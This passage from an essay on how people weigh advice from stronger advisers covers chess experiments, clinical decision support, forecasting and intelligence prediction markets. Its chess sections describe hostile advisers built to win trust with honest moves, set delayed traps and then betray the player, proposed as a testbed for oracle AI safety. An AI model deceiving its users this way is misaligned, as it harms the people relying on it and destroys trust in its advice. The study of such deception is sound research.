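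The distortion does the most damage when what people want to believe differs from what they already believe. Take a voter who favors a tax cut but suspects that it will increase the deficit. An adviser that leans toward her wishes could talk her out of a suspicion that may be correct. It has less room to mislead someone who already believes that the tax cut will pay for itself. The usual worry about echo chambers, by contrast, concerns people whose wishes and beliefs already match. Users who know less, and so most need advice, also receive less accurate and more slanted answers.

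Egorov and Sonin's work is theoretical, so it does not measure how strongly any actual chatbot behaves this way, but it does suggest a test. Researchers could ask an AI the same question while independently varying the politics and the prior beliefs that the user professes. They could then use the differences in its answers to estimate how much the AI responds to the facts, even though they cannot change the facts.

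### Friendly and hostile advisers in chess

Chess is useful for studying these problems because chess programs have long been much stronger than any human, and researchers can check afterwards whether a move was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes two kinds of chess adviser, one built to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player gets one at random and knows the odds but not which it is. The harmful adviser is likely enough that always ignoring the advice beats always following it, so the advice is worth having only if the player can tell when to follow it.

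Miller and colleagues would train the advisers by having programs play one another millions of times, as DeepMind did with its chess program AlphaZero. They would need four programs: the two advisers, a player and an opponent. They would train the opponent separately so that it does not adapt to the player having advisers. To see whether the advice influences the player, they could have it choose a move before it receives the advice and then let it keep that move or switch, much as in the judge-adviser experiments. Humans could later replace the player program.

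One result to look for is how probable it must be that the adviser is friendly before players stop ignoring it. Learning from a powerful but untrusted AI would look less promising if that threshold were 40% than if it were 20%.

Some situations can't show how well people judge an adviser's aims. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only the adviser knows which. Guessing wins 10% of the time, while following the adviser wins whenever it is friendly, so a player should obey even if the adviser is 85% likely to be hostile. A player who has almost lost should also obey, because bad advice can do little further harm. Miller and colleagues would exclude such cases because they require no judgment.

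A hostile chess adviser has a harder task than the hostile financial adviser in the table. Recommending an obviously bad move would reveal its hostility, so it has to steer the game toward positions where a move looks good but turns out badly several turns later. It must understand how people see the board as well as how to play. The adviser loses its influence for the rest of the game if the player notices the trap in time. Recommending strong moves to win trust is also risky, because the player may reach a position good enough to win without further help.

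A player who half suspects a friendly adviser will reject its best move if that move looks strange or wrong, as the best move often does in endgames that computers have solved completely. Explaining the move may not help, because a hostile adviser could say anything that a friendly one can. So the friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong. When the best move doesn't look strong, the player gets a weaker one, even though the adviser knew the better move. Designers of chess engines that suit weaker partners face a similar trade-off.

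### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 a group of volunteers tried a small human version, which one of them described in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, who discussed the moves with him in an online chat. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. Each game had a limit of three hours.

| | First game | Second game |
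|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated about 800 to 900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | About 1500 to 1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200 to 1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

(The first game's ratings are rough equivalents on the US Chess Federation's scale. The second game's come from the website Chess.com, whose ratings are not directly comparable.)

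The usual rating formula gives a player 400 points weaker than the opponent an expected score of about 9%, so Alex would probably have lost without help. He concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of a good one, and he took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good.

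At the end, Alex was nevertheless 70% confident that the honest adviser was aphyer, who was one of the deceivers. Aphyer had planned to give almost entirely honest advice, gain Alex's trust and betray him later. Aphyer gained that trust easily. At one point, without telling the other two advisers, Alex played a move that aphyer had mentioned in passing. But the computer played so badly that the game ended before aphyer could do real damage. Aphyer thought that another 15 moves might well have been enough.

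Aphyer even helped Alex by accident. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake. Aphyer thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played something else. Computer analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped.

Nine moves later the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position. Everyone found this suspicious, and Alex chose another move and still won easily. Afterwards the honest adviser wondered whether he should have kept suspicious-looking moves to himself, even when he thought they were right. But he called helping someone by being less than honest "a really risky sort of thing to do", and doubted that he could have done it well. A reader suggested that he could instead have openly named the move he thought best, admitted that it looked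 suspicious and recommended a safer one.

Max lost the second game. He often struggled with chess notation and sometimes played a move that nobody had suggested. On move 22, one of the deceivers urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was checkmated 11 moves later. Max said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who urged the capture was lying, though he may have become sure only after the blunder. He had not realized that there were two liars, but once he knew, he identified the other with 90% confidence.

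So Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser, and Max lost even though he identified the liars. Max's advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they had to fall back on general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show that his suggestions were better. This is consistent with advice becoming harder to judge as the gap in skill grows.

Two games are too few to estimate how often people in this position win. With one win, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player's experience, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't tell whether the wider gap in skill caused the different results. The organizer blamed Max's loss partly on the confusion over notation and the shortage of time. A critic replied that people relying on much more capable advisers would also be confused and short of time, so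 the experiment should include those conditions.

There were no comparison games in which the same players had only honest advisers or no advisers. Without those games, even a long series of results would not show how much the liars hurt the players' performance, or how much good advice the players refused for fear of being deceived. The advisers were also ordinary club players who made mistakes, whereas Miller and colleagues had superhuman advisers in mind.

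## Medicine: how clinicians and patients treat recommendations

Two of the three advisers in each of those chess games were lying. Most medical advisers want the patient to recover, but clinicians and patients still don't use much of their advice. A recipient may never see a recommendation, may not believe it, may believe it but fail to act, or may act on it for a while and then stop. There are also often two recipients in a row, because a computer advises a clinician, who then advises a patient.

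### Two early programs

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a standard form, and the program used Bayes' rule to work out how likely each disease was, based on how often earlier patients with that disease had the same symptoms. In a 1972 trial with 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

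A later trial covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals. Doctors' initial diagnoses were right 45.6% of the time before the computer system was introduced and 65.3% of the time with it. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Some of the gain probably came from the standard forms and from feedback on doctors' earlier diagnoses, neither of which requires a computer. Even so, few hospitals adopted the system.

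MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had chosen each treatment. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. No hospital used MYCIN in routine care.

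MYCIN's designers expected doctors to distrust the program, so they let users question it. When it asked for a fact, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed that fact. Typing "HOW" displayed the rules behind a conclusion. In a 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice above every other feature, including never being wrong.

MYCIN could explain its advice but was impractical to use. It ran on a large research computer with no link to patient records, and doctors had to type in answers to a long series of questions before an explanation could help them.

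### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital software warns prescribers about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, but they dismiss most of the warnings. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Felisberto and colleagues estimated that prescribers override about 90% of drug interaction alerts.

Many overrides are sensible, for example when the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians at a US hospital overrode 73% of the alerts they studied, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians accepted 27, rightly dismissed about 44 and wrongly dismissed about 29. If they were right to accept all 27, they dismissed just over half of the alerts they should have accepted.

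In a 2018 study of intensive care units by Wong and colleagues, about 82% of overrides of medication alerts were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were about six times as likely to be linked to actual or potential harm from a drug. A prescriber who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Alerts and reminders still improve care somewhat. Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled 108 studies of decision support, covering more than a million patients, and found that it raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the smaller set of trials that measured patients' health, the share reaching targets such as a healthy blood pressure rose by a median of only 0.3 points. An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* (2011), found a similar pattern. About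 half of the trials that measured the care clinicians gave showed a significant improvement (25 of 48), compared with under a third of those that measured effects on patients (11 of 36).

### Radiologists who move too little, and sometimes the wrong way

Agarwal and colleagues studied advice under more favorable conditions than an alert, which interrupts a doctor who did not ask for help. The advice in their study was part of the task and came with training. The 227 participants, all professional radiologists, judged the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-rays alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

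The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists moved their probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI. The model that fitted best was

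log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction alone should multiply the odds of disease. If the AI's information and the radiologist's were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 10. Under independence, the right answer is odds of 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 35%.

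Radiologists who give good advice too little weight should still do better than they would with no advice, because even a small adjustment toward it helps. The harm comes from their also treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though the two overlap because they come from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the AI puts this patient's probability at 30%, and the radiologist, who has noticed a shadow, puts it at 50%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence of disease because it is well above the 10% base rate, and the estimated weights raise the radiologist's estimate to 59%. But the AI's estimate also reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives much more than 30% when such a shadow means disease, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate.

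Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by whether this account predicts that the AI would help or mislead. In the 25% where the AI should have helped, the average error fell by 0.095, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In the 23% where the AI should have misled, the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52%, where the account makes no clear prediction, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by share of readings, these changes nearly cancel out, which is why the average effect looked like indifference to the AI.

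Dislike of the tool is an unlikely explanation, since only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave no reasons, so the exact division of cases would differ for a newer system.

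### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested an adviser that could give reasons. The researchers asked 50 US physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour. All could use the usual reference materials, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group a physician was in.

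| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those with only their usual resources (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with usual resources, though that interval was also wide (2 to 30). If these point estimates are accurate, access to GPT-4 gave physicians about an eighth of the improvement they would have gained by matching its score.

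The physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. This matters because a physician who never got the right answer from the model did not reject any advice. A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians cases in which they had to decide what to do next and there was no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it, so physicians can benefit from a model's help.

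The gap in ability has since grown. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked without the system, so the study measures how much its advice could have helped them, but not how much of it they would have followed.

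### Getting advice to clinicians in time

The most detailed record of how a working medical service raised uptake comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a language model that checks their work.

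In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers rated 85 of 100 sampled responses good or outstanding and none unsafe, yet clinicians often ignored advice that was correct and practical.

The second version ran automatically as the clinician filled in the record. It displayed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their plan unchanged. Penda randomly gave this version to half of its clinicians. It ran invisibly for the other half, so that the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

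At first the visible alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda reviewed these alerts, found them generally sound, and looked for reasons why clinicians were not acting on them:

- Responses were slow when many clinicians used the system at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.
- Advice that arrived when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan already and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.
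- Red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history taught clinicians to ignore red alerts, so Penda raised the threshold.
- Some clinicians did not realize how often they ignored alerts. Penda told each one how they ranked against their peers, and respected colleagues gave weekly coaching.

The share of visits that ended in red then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a record came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the first group. Before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors had been 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, so they seem to have learned from earlier alerts.

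Penda made its changes at about the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of speed and coaching. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and helped run it. The physicians also judged written records, and a clinician can pass both the software's checks and a reviewer's by writing a better note without treating the patient any better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda's clinics, designed to measure effects on patients' health. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval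 ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool kept better records, as in the earlier study.

Michigan Public (2026) spoke to Njeri, a clinician who credits the tool with a child's diagnosis that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such cases could be real but too rare to change the overall recovery rate, since nearly everyone in the trial recovered anyway.

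Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% in part, and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. A count of accepted and rejected advice would therefore miss most of the unjustified decisions.

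### Telling right advice from wrong

Clinicians can accept bad advice as well as ignore good advice, but few medical trials report how often they accept bad advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician separately examined every patient and provided the actual treatment.

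The health workers revised their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped in 95% of cases. They reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of cases, perhaps because reporting one meant extra paperwork. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

The researchers checked whether each of the model's recommendations would bring the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. The table shows how often health workers followed each kind, worked out from the average numbers per patient.

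| Type of recommendation | Followed if closer to the physician's plan | Followed if further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including changes to the notes | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers were barely better than chance at picking out the good recommendations. They did better on prescriptions and on advice to patients, but hardly distinguished useful tests from useless ones. The model made only about three helpful recommendations for every two unhelpful ones, so more persuasive comments would have led the health workers to adopt many more unhelpful changes as well as more helpful ones.

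The physician's plan is an imperfect standard of correctness, and another language model did the sorting. When senior doctors from a teaching hospital reviewed 59 of the cases on paper, they clearly preferred the revised plans, partly because they gave more weight to untreated high blood pressure. But laboratory tests also provided little evidence in the model's favor. Health workers added 27 anemia tests because of its advice, and one came back positive.

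Health workers sometimes accepted a recommendation but then applied it incorrectly. One received advice from the model to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the mistake would have done no harm in this case.

More highly trained clinicians are better at spotting bad advice but can still be misled by it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. About 70% did so. Those who received answers with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

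Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions using an AI that explained its answers. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, an AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time (21/34) for such explanations to help laypeople on average. When the AI was wrong, experienced physicians' accuracy stayed steady, and medical students' results were between those of physicians and laypeople.

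Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. Penda's tool avoids this by showing its comments only after the clinician has written something down, but by then it starts to become awkward for the clinician to change their mind.

### Fear of liability

A doctor who believes a recommendation may still hesitate to follow it for fear of being sued. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that US malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because it protects those who follow standard care. Under such a rule, doctors take the most legal risk when they follow unusual advice, which is also where a better adviser could help most.

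Evidence from mock jurors is more mixed. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

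Ignoring an AI's finding can make a clinician look negligent. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, compared with 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and 50% when the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow up everything the AI flags, including false positives.

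These experiments measure what jurors think, which doctors may not know or act on. Agarwal and colleagues did check whether their radiologists behaved as if they feared lawsuits, which would mean raising their estimates when the AI's was higher and never lowering them. Instead, the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a patient had no abnormality, and they became more accurate. But these were old cases with no risk of a lawsuit, so the result is weak evidence about fear of liability in ordinary practice.

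### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on advice may become worse at judging it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

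The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have caused the 6-point fall in three months. If the AI did cause it, the fall would be alarming, especially since these doctors were experienced. The centers recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have had less time for each patient. Detection with the AI was 25.3%, also lower than before it arrived. Since such systems usually raise detection, the lower rate may reflect this time pressure, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

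If the loss of skill is real, the value of human review changes over time, because a doctor who finds fewer growths alone gains more from the AI but is also less likely to notice what it misses. Penda's clinicians seem to have gained skill instead, as they made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. Penda's tool gave feedback on decisions clinicians had already made, while the colonoscopy system highlighted growths as the doctor was looking for them. That difference might explain the opposite results, but no trial has compared the two designs directly.

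### Whether patients believe the doctor

After a clinician accepts the right advice, the patient must accept it too. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) tested how much patients' acceptance depends on who gives the advice. They recruited Black men in Oakland, California, for a free health check and randomly assigned each one to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men first saw a photograph of their doctor and chose which preventive services they wanted. They could change their choices after meeting him.

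The photograph made no clear difference. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were more likely to choose each service, especially those that required a needle. They were roughly 50% more likely to agree to a diabetes test and 70% more likely to agree to a cholesterol test. Since the services on offer were the same, the conversation must have changed how the men regarded them. The men talked more about their health with Black doctors, which suggests better communication, but the experiment involved only 14 doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

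A patient who consults a chatbot has no such relationship and also has to decide what to tell it. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, while others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out important symptoms. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 35% of the time, so about half of the relevant conditions the models named in conversation were missing from participants' conclusions.

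People without a language model were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at deciding where to seek help. The models often mentioned several possibilities, and participants could not tell which was right. The participants were role-playing, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Longoni and colleagues suggest that patients feel too unusual for an algorithm, but this cannot explain much here because the cases were not the participants' own.

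### Treatment that patients do not keep up

Many patients accept a prescription and never take the drug. Fischer and colleagues (2010) followed more than 80,000 electronic prescriptions for new medications in the United States and found that patients never collected 28% of them. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with long-term illnesses in rich countries take their treatment as recommended.

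Cost is part of the reason patients don't take drugs as prescribed. In a 2011 trial by Choudhry and colleagues, an insurer gave 5,855 people who had recently had a heart attack either free preventive drugs or their usual coverage. With usual coverage, between 36% and 49% took each type of drug as prescribed. Making the drugs free raised this by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so most patients who missed doses must have had other reasons, such as side effects, forgetting, or feeling well without the drugs.

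Researchers have struggled to find better ways to help patients take their medication. Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2014) reviewed 182 trials of such methods. Seventeen were of the highest quality, and only five of those showed improvements in both medication use and patients' health. Most of the successful methods were complicated and involved frequent contact with a pharmacist or nurse.

In Swedish records on 63 medication guidelines, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) found that patients better placed to judge the advice for themselves followed it less often. People with no doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among otherwise similar people who were doctors or their close relatives. Confusion and poor communication therefore cannot fully explain why patients depart from guidelines, since both should be less common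 in a doctor's family.

The better-informed families may have known when a guideline did not suit them, or they may have been overconfident. Another Swedish study gives reason to doubt that they were harming themselves. Chen, Persson and Polyakova used lotteries for medical school places, among other methods, and found that having a doctor in the family improves people's health and lengthens their lives. A service that rated patients only by how often they followed its recommendations would rate these families slightly below everyone else.

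## Forecasts: when a better prediction changes a decision

A manager who overrides a sales forecast can compare the forecast and their own number with actual sales a few weeks later, whereas a patient who ignores a guideline may never learn whether following it would have helped. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned from feedback whom to trust, so good advice should be accepted most easily in forecasting, but often it isn't. Sometimes nobody compares the forecasts with the outcomes, and sometimes the forecast doesn't bear on the decision.

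### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods usually start with a computer's forecast of demand for each product. Planners then meet and decide whether to change it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

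*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives separate figures for three manufacturers that forecast monthly and a retailer that forecast weekly. The table shows median errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Computer's error | Error after adjustment | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% of the time |
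| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled the typical error. Their smaller increases were in the right direction only 36% of the time. The manufacturers' increases look better in the table than they were because the table reports medians, which a few very large errors barely change. These increases raised the mean error from 29% to 40%.

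The retailer's staff often confused how much they expected to sell with how much they wanted in stock, which probably explains much of their bias. They also had some reason to distrust the computer's forecasts, since repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate.

These planners saw actual sales every week or month, but their software did not reliably show whether their past adjustments had helped. They could not explain old adjustments from their notes, and none of the companies reviewed why adjustments had gone in the wrong direction. A better display might not have been enough, though. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a screen showed that this was losing them accuracy and money.

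### Private information or misplaced confidence

Companies let managers override algorithms because managers may have information that the algorithm lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode 71% of the recommendations they received from a data-driven tool, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But their overrides helped for products with little sales history.

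That exception suggests that the merchants had information about new products that the tool lacked, perhaps from suppliers or customers. The tool learns from past sales, and a new product has few or none. When a product has years of sales data, a merchant can add less to the forecast, and overrides are more likely to reflect misplaced confidence. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the retailer's buyers could choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to divide the stock among stores.

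Many managers probably have some private information and also too much confidence in it. A company can measure the mix from its own records. Suppose that when planners raise a forecast from 100 units to 150, sales turn out to be 110 on average. The planners were right to expect more than 100, but only a fifth of their adjustment was justified. More generally, the company can estimate *k* in

actual sales − computer's forecast = *k* × (planners' forecast − computer's forecast).

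If *k* is 1, the adjustments are the right size on average. If it is 0, they contain no useful information. If it is between 0 and 1, the planners know something but overreact to it, and if it is above 1, they adjust too little.

Fildes and colleagues similarly used earlier forecasts to estimate how much weight to give the computer's forecast and the planners' adjustment, then applied those weights to later forecasts. For the retailer's upward adjustments, this cut the mean error from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly below the computer's 30.3%. So adjustments that made forecasts worse when taken at face value may still have contained some information, although part of the gain could have come from correcting the computer's own bias. For the manufacturers' downward adjustments, the mean error hardly changed (29.8% to 28.6%), because those planners were already giving their information about the right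 weight.

The researchers also tested what would happen if companies banned the smaller half of all adjustments. The ban would not have improved forecasts much where the adjustments were upward, and would have made them worse where the adjustments were downward. Small adjustments were often wrong, but too small to do much damage.

A single *k* for the whole company would hide these differences, so it is better to estimate *k* separately for increases and decreases, and for new and established products. If planners also recorded their reasons before they learned the result, the company could find out, for example, that they judge the weather well but expect too much from promotions.

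Scoring is harder when the decision affects the outcome. Two forecasts of the same sales can both be compared with actual sales, but a shop that charges £20 can't observe what it would have sold at £15. To compare two ways of setting prices, it needs an experiment that varies who sets them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the effect of managers' overrides at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices.

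Managers who usually add nothing can still catch gross errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe an automated pricing failure that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A manager doesn't need special knowledge of the market to stop an error like this.

### Accurate forecasts that intelligence agencies did not use

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded contracts on world events, using points instead of money. For example, a price of 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon implies about a 60% chance of a test. Around 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in conventional intelligence reports. The agencies also funded a public forecasting competition. Its winner, the Good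 Judgment Project, did better than the prediction market, partly by identifying the best forecasters and giving their predictions more weight.

Analysts made almost no use of either the prediction market or the forecasting competition. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the prediction market. None knew of any attempt to use forecasts like the competition's in a finished report.

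Nearly half of the interviewees (48%) said that analysts and policymakers did not appreciate how accurate the forecasts were. One former skeptic had assumed that the forecasters were bored and had no real job. A published record of accuracy could help with this, but it would not fix a problem that more interviewees (56%) cited, which was decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. One said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

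Officials can have a sound reason to ignore a good forecast if it would not change their decision. Suppose evacuating an embassy does 10 units of harm, and an attack on a staffed embassy would do 100. Officials should then evacuate whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. If a better forecast raises their estimate from 20% to 40%, they evacuate either way and gain nothing from it. A smaller increase, from 5% to 15%, crosses the 10% threshold, so they evacuate instead of staying and reduce the expected harm from 15 to 10.

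The most common explanation (60%) was bureaucratic. Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be nervous about numerical forecasts because the forecasts would create a record of mistakes. Scoring forecasts may help recipients choose an adviser, but it also gives people a reason to resist if their own judgments would be scored.

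Only two of the 25 interviewees blamed a lack of transparency, although many wanted an explanation of the method when asked what should accompany a forecast. Interviewees expected a powerful sponsor to help more. One thought a few stories of forecasts that had influenced senior policymakers would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

These percentages are rough. The researchers produced them by categorizing answers to a question about how to make forecasting programs permanent. The interviewees already knew the projects, so doubts about accuracy may be more common among other analysts.

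### When a forecast changes what farmers do

Indian farmers must choose what to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon lowers yields, so a forecast of its arrival could help them choose. But the only long-range forecast widely available to them predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, which is a poor guide to when rain will reach the rest of the country.

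Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, offered some farmers in the state of Telangana a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would start in their region. The researchers randomly assigned 250 villages, with about five farmers in each, to receive the forecast, insurance against a late monsoon, or neither. To measure beliefs, they asked farmers to spread ten beans across a calendar of roughly two-week periods, putting more beans on the periods when they thought the monsoon was more likely to start.

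The forecast was right. Farmers in villages that received it had beliefs 26% closer to the actual arrival, off by about 7 days on average instead of 10. This corresponds to a weight of advice of roughly 0.26, or 0.3 allowing for the farmers who declined the forecast. That is at the low end of what laboratory studies find, even though a respected research organization helped deliver the forecast.

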